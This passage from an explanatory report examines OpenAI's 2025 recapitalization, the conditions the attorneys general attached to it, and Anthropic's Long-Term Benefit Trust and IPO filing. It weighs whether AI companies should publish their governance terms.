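In February 2022, years before the public plan to restructure, Altman shared a proposal with Microsoft to remove the nonprofit "from formal control to mitigate private benefit risk", according to Ithildin's summary of the court order. Private benefit is a tax-law term for a charity serving private interests, and a charity that does so can lose its tax exemption. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that it would end its capped-profit structure. Microsoft's approval rights covered this change too.

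OpenAI completed the recapitalization on 28 October 2025, replacing the target redemptions with ordinary shares in a new public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group. The value of these shares is not capped. Microsoft received about 27% and the nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, received 26%. The nonprofit also received a warrant, a right to additional shares if OpenAI Group's share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years. OpenAI committed to buying $250 billion of Microsoft's Azure services. OpenAI's revenue-sharing payments to Microsoft are still capped, at $38 billion, according to a report in The Information that GeekWire cited.

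Whether the nonprofit gained depends on how successful OpenAI becomes. If OpenAI eventually pays out $300 billion, the nonprofit would have received about $31 billion under the 2023 targets, without any increases, and would receive $78 billion under the new terms, which give it 26%. If OpenAI pays out $500 billion, the nonprofit would have received about $231 billion under the old terms and would receive $130 billion under the new ones. Both arrangements give the nonprofit the same amount if the total is about $363 billion, or about $484 billion after five increases in the target for Microsoft's 2023 investment. These estimates ignore the warrant and investors who arrived after 2023. They suggest that the nonprofit gained protection in case OpenAI is only moderately successful, but gave up most of the benefit of extraordinary success, the outcome the capped profit was designed for.

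OpenAI and Microsoft emphasize that the change created one of the best-funded nonprofits in the world, with a stake approaching $200 billion by the time of the trial. Toberoff, Musk's lawyer, replied that this nonprofit does not develop AGI and has no expertise in AI safety. Nadella testified that he was not aware of any full-time employees at the nonprofit before March 2026.

The attorneys general of Delaware and California agreed not to oppose the recapitalization, on conditions that mostly concerned control and safety. Delaware's announcement included these requirements:

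- The nonprofit appoints OpenAI Group's directors and can remove them.
- On safety and security questions, those directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests.
- The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can require OpenAI to halt the release of a model.
- The committee's chair may not sit on OpenAI Group's board.
- Within a year, at least two of the nonprofit's directors, including that chair, must not be on OpenAI Group's board.

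The committee's power to halt a release resembles the "second key" that Altman proposed in 2015 but that the nonprofit's first bylaws left out. The committee's independence is limited because the two boards overlap. According to Toberoff, all but one of the nonprofit's directors were also voting members of OpenAI Group's board in May 2026. The nonprofit had until October 2026 to have a second director who was not on OpenAI Group's board.

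The public can see more of the new structure than of the old one. OpenAI Group's certificate of incorporation is public, and so is the memorandum of understanding between California's attorney general and OpenAI, which sets out the conditions. OpenAI Group's bylaws, shareholder agreements and full contracts with Microsoft do not appear to be public. A stock market listing, which Luciano-Adams reported was expected later in 2026, would require OpenAI to file its bylaws and most important contracts, though it could still redact some commercial terms.

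## Whether the case shows that AI companies should publish their governance terms

Campaigners were asking OpenAI and its competitor Anthropic to publish their governance terms before most of the evidence in Musk's lawsuit became public. The evidence helps outsiders judge whether that demand is justified, because they can now compare OpenAI's public descriptions of its structure with parts of the contracts.

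### Who used the court record

*Not for Private Gain*, an April 2025 open letter against OpenAI's restructuring, quoted OpenAI's court filings from the lawsuit on why it wanted to restructure. OpenAI had written that recent investors insisted on terms that would let some drop funding commitments and others take their money back with interest if it failed to simplify its capital structure. A follow-up letter in May cited OpenAI's counterclaims to show that the nonprofit wholly owned the company managing the for-profit arm. OpenAI had also explained this on its website.

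The letters therefore drew on OpenAI's arguments in court, not on private contracts. The trial exhibits and the target for each Microsoft investment became public in 2026, too late to be used in the letters or to affect the October 2025 recapitalization.

Other demands had a different basis. Campaigners who wrote to OpenAI in August 2025 appealed mainly to its status as a charity, and those who questioned Anthropic based their questions on gaps in how the company described itself.

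### What campaigners asked OpenAI

On 4 August 2025 more than 100 experts, public figures, former OpenAI staff and civil society groups published an open letter to OpenAI. Signatories included the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and the economist Oliver Hart, both Nobel laureates. Encode (2025), an advocacy group whose general counsel helped lead the campaign, listed the subjects of its seven questions:

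- OpenAI's legal duty to put its charitable mission first;
- whether the nonprofit would lose power;
- directors' possible financial conflicts of interest;
- the caps on investors' profits;
- the commercial use of AGI;
- OpenAI's commitment to its Charter;
- the operating agreement between the nonprofit and its for-profit subsidiary.

Encode argued that OpenAI's mission to benefit all of humanity makes everyone a legal beneficiary of the charity and so gives them an interest in whether it follows its terms. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a watchdog group that helped organize the letter, said it was time for OpenAI's leaders "to show the receipts".

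The more detailed *Not for Private Gain* letters assessed whether six safeguards that OpenAI had described in public would survive the restructuring. One was the OpenAI Charter's promise to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, and to help it instead. The table gives the letters' assessments of OpenAI's original plan and of the plan it announced on 5 May 2025, under which the nonprofit would keep control.

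| Safeguard | Original plan | Revised plan |
|---|---|---|
| Profit comes second to the charitable purpose | No | No by default |
| Leaders owe a duty to that purpose, which attorneys general can enforce | No | No by default |
| Investors' profits are capped | Rumored no | No |
| Most directors are independent | Unknown | Unknown |
| AGI belongs to the nonprofit | No by default | No by default |
| OpenAI will stop competing and assist | Unknown | Unknown |

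"By default" means the signatories applied ordinary Delaware law wherever OpenAI had not announced a special term. This method was reasonable, but it meant they were partly criticizing a plan OpenAI might not adopt. OpenAI later accepted one special term, under which OpenAI Group's directors may consider only the mission on safety and security questions.

Not having the operating agreement also weakened the proposals in *Not for Private Gain*'s May letter. The signatories asked the attorneys general to secure for the nonprofit at least the powers it held under that agreement, but they couldn't list those powers because the agreement was "not publicly available".

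OpenAI told officials more than it told the public. On 15 May 2025, its lawyers sent California's attorney general a 13-page letter, which a leader of the nonprofit coalition passed to a journalist. According to the journalist's article, *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General*, the lawyers confirmed that the nonprofit's board would be able to fire the new company's directors, which press coverage had left unclear. They also wrote that the nonprofit would have "access to" the company's technology, which the journalist took to mean a license rather than ownership. They promised that the nonprofit would keep control as before, but acknowledged that the new company's directors would have to balance shareholders' interests against the public benefit.

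### The demand that Anthropic publish its trust agreement

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust elects some of the company's directors. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* described five members who have no financial stake in the company and would eventually choose most of the board. Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023), writing as the company's outside lawyers, also summarized the Trust in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. Both accounts said that a sufficiently large majority of stockholders could change the Trust without the trustees' consent, but neither gave the percentage.

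*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post on the website AI Lab Watch, argued that this percentage was crucial. A few large investors, perhaps including Amazon and Google, might hold enough shares to overrule the trustees. Even if they never did, the possibility could discourage trustees from opposing them. The post called on Anthropic to publish the Trust Agreement and announce any changes to it. Its author suspected that Anthropic was hiding weak terms, since publishing them otherwise seemed to have little downside. That inference is shaky, because companies keep most contracts private out of habit.

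The author then obtained Anthropic's certificate of incorporation from Delaware. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* reported that changing the Trust by amending the certificate required a stockholder vote and the approval of at least 75% of the board. Once the Trust had elected three of five directors, those directors could block such an amendment. But stockholders might have other powers under the Trust Agreement, which the author could not see. The author became less worried about a clause letting long-standing stockholders enforce the Trust after an independent adviser said it was normal in Delaware. Although outside scrutiny can embarrass a company, it can also help by clearing up concerns like this one.

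Two years later, the main gap remained. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, posted on 7 October 2026, loops (2026) found nothing in the latest certificate that lets stockholders override the Trust without its consent, and inferred that any such power must be in the unpublished Trust Agreement. A separate Voting Agreement, also unpublished, might restrict which directors the Trust could choose. loops asked Anthropic to publish both agreements. On 22 October, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, still called the Trust opaque.

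Anthropic made its registration statement for a stock-market listing public four days later, with 33 exhibits. According to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, they included:

- the Trust's agreement and a founders' agreement;
- five certificate and bylaw documents;
- an investors' rights agreement and a stockholders' agreement;
- two agreements giving the chief executive the votes of charities that own shares.

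It is unclear whether the stockholders' agreement replaced the Voting Agreement.

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) stated that the Trust elects and removes a majority of the directors. A company owned by the seven founders would receive one special share carrying 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the remaining directors. Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, noted that the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded that the founders and employees together could overrule the Trust.

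The filing let readers study who could override the trustees, which the official summaries had left vague. But it described the structure planned for the listing, so it may not show the terms that applied in earlier years.

### Whether official summaries misled the public

OpenAI accurately published some of its operating agreement, including the clause that put the mission ahead of profit. The more doubtful statements were about control and money. In written testimony to a Senate subcommittee in May 2023, Altman called the for-profit operations "fully controlled by the Nonprofit". He also said that "binding legal commitments" capped profits and that the nonprofit alone would govern AGI.

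The court record shows that Microsoft held approval rights, which made "fully controlled" an overstatement. OpenAI can fairly reply that investors often hold vetoes and that Microsoft apparently never used its own. The statement about caps was accurate but omitted the yearly increase in at least one of Microsoft's targets. The statement about AGI is still hard to check without the full contracts.

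Anthropic's summaries had a different weakness. The term "supermajority" was correct, but without the required threshold, readers couldn't tell whether two or three investors could overrule the trustees. The evidence from both companies therefore supports publishing the text of important clauses, even when the summaries contain nothing false.

### Whether publication would have prevented Musk's lawsuit

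Publishing the governance terms probably would not have prevented Musk's lawsuit. Musk had the OpenAI LP term sheet in August 2018, so he knew the basic plan five and a half years before he first sued. His central complaint was about what his co-founders had told him, which no operating agreement could have settled. He also later had a competing company.

Publishing the 2019 and 2023 agreements might have narrowed the dispute over what changed in 2023 and when Musk could have known. He argued that the decisive breach came with Microsoft's 2023 investment, and he could not have learned from the 2018 term sheet what Microsoft would receive. But in 2023 his lawyer could arrange to inspect papers at OpenAI's headquarters. The people who signed the open letters had no such option, so their argument for publication doesn't depend on whether it would have satisfied Musk.

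The verdict was that Musk sued too late. If the time limit for suing depends on when a donor knew or should have known of a breach, a published contract also makes that date easier to establish. Donors could act while the company could still change course, instead of after investors had put in billions of dollars. Companies would benefit too, because donors from years earlier would find it harder to claim they hadn't known of a breach.

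Publication would have mixed effects on donors. It could start the time limit for suing even for a donor who never read the documents or did not understand them, and who might then lose a valid claim. Most members of the public could not sue OpenAI over its charitable purpose, so earlier disclosure would mainly help them persuade an attorney general to act.

### The case for keeping the terms private

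OpenAI defended withholding its documents as normal practice. Campaigners can reply that few charities control a company developing technology that its own leaders consider potentially catastrophic. The legal part of their argument applies only to OpenAI, because Anthropic has never been a charity. For Anthropic, the argument relies on its stated purpose of benefiting humanity, which gives a moral reason to publish but no legal duty.

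Confidentiality is a stronger objection. OpenAI raised it during the lawsuit when it resisted handing over planning documents, and prices and negotiating plans can help competitors. Voting rules and directors' duties are less sensitive, and Anthropic's filing shows that a company can disclose them while withholding commercial terms. Rijo found that Anthropic had blacked out chip prices and the revenue targets that unlock Google's funding. US securities rules allow companies to redact information that is confidential and not material to investors. Anthropic had an unusual incentive to disclose the rest, however. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reported that the company expected to keep about $117 billion from the listing and a private share sale.

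Attorneys general can inspect contracts without publishing them, and OpenAI's experience shows that this can work. Officials attached conditions to the recapitalization, including the nonprofit's right to remove directors. The *Not for Private Gain* signatories had asked for this right, though it is unclear whether their letters influenced the officials.

Private review still left officials dependent on OpenAI's account of disputed matters. OpenAI's lawyers told California's attorney general that many potential investors had declined to join recent funding rounds because of the company's structure. The journalist who reported on the letter noted that Bloomberg had earlier described one of those rounds as oversubscribed. The lawyers also portrayed criticism of the restructuring as serving Musk and other competitors. The *Not for Private Gain* group answered that it had no funding from OpenAI's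 competitors and that none of its signatories worked for one. Critics could challenge these statements only because they had seen the letter. Private review would be less of a safeguard at Anthropic, because attorneys general have no comparable power to make an ordinary public benefit corporation put its purpose before profit.

One compromise might be the AI Lab Watch post's suggestion that an independent auditor read Anthropic's Trust Agreement and publish an assessment. This would protect commercial secrets and could answer a narrow question, such as whether three investors could remove the trustees. But the assessment would become outdated if the company amended the agreement, and it would cover only the risks the auditor had considered. Morley and colleagues knew the agreement well but omitted the percentage that critics most wanted, although they were Anthropic's lawyers and an independent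 auditor might have included it.

Even publishing all its governance terms would not make a company obey them. According to *Not for Private Gain*'s May letter, only significant shareholders can enforce a Delaware public benefit corporation's mission, and there was no reported case of them doing so. ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) reported experts' view that Anthropic's terms leave it wide discretion over how to measure its benefit to society. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, expected the real test to come when pursuing that benefit "becomes costly".

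OpenAI's crisis of November 2023 shows the limits of written powers. The board had clear authority to fire Altman, but it reinstated him after employees threatened to follow him to Microsoft. One former employee told a journalist that staff were in the middle of a share sale with "millions of dollars on the line". Outsiders who had read every governing document could still have failed to predict the outcome.

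Publishing governance terms would help most by exposing structures that are weak by design, such as a trust that a few investors can abolish. It would reveal much less about whether directors will use their powers under pressure. That limit does not justify secrecy, because outsiders cannot press a company to follow terms they cannot read.

### How the routes to disclosure compare

Some organizations publish such documents voluntarily. The Oversight Board (2026), which reviews Meta's decisions about online content, has released the agreement behind its Delaware trust, including amendments from December 2025. The Oversight Board does not choose Meta's directors, so investors probably care less about its agreement than about Anthropic's. Its example still shows that an organization can publish a trust agreement and keep the published version up to date.

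| Route | Example | What became public | Timing | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary release | Oversight Board | Trust agreement with amendments | When the organization chooses | It can stop publishing |
| State records | Anthropic's certificate | Rules for amending the certificate | On request | Private agreements |
| Regulators | California's memorandum with OpenAI | Conditions on safety and control | When OpenAI completed its recapitalization | Bylaws and full contracts with Microsoft |
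| Lawsuit | *Musk v. Altman* | 2018 term sheet, Microsoft's targets and approval rights | Three to eight years later | Full operating agreement |
| Stock-market listing | Anthropic's October 2026 filing | Trust agreement, bylaws, investor agreements | Less than four weeks before trading began | Some commercial terms |

A stock market listing gave the most complete view of a company's current governance, and unlike a lawsuit, it did not require an opponent with the money and motive to sue. But the company controls the timing, and one that stays private does not have to file. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic first filed confidentially on 1 June, almost five months before the public could read the filing.

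OpenAI has also started this process, having submitted a confidential draft by 8 June 2026, according to Associated Press' *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* (2026). No public version appears to have followed by early December, so the filing has not yet added any governance documents to the public record. If OpenAI goes ahead, US rules require it to publish the filing at least 15 days before it starts marketing the shares to investors.
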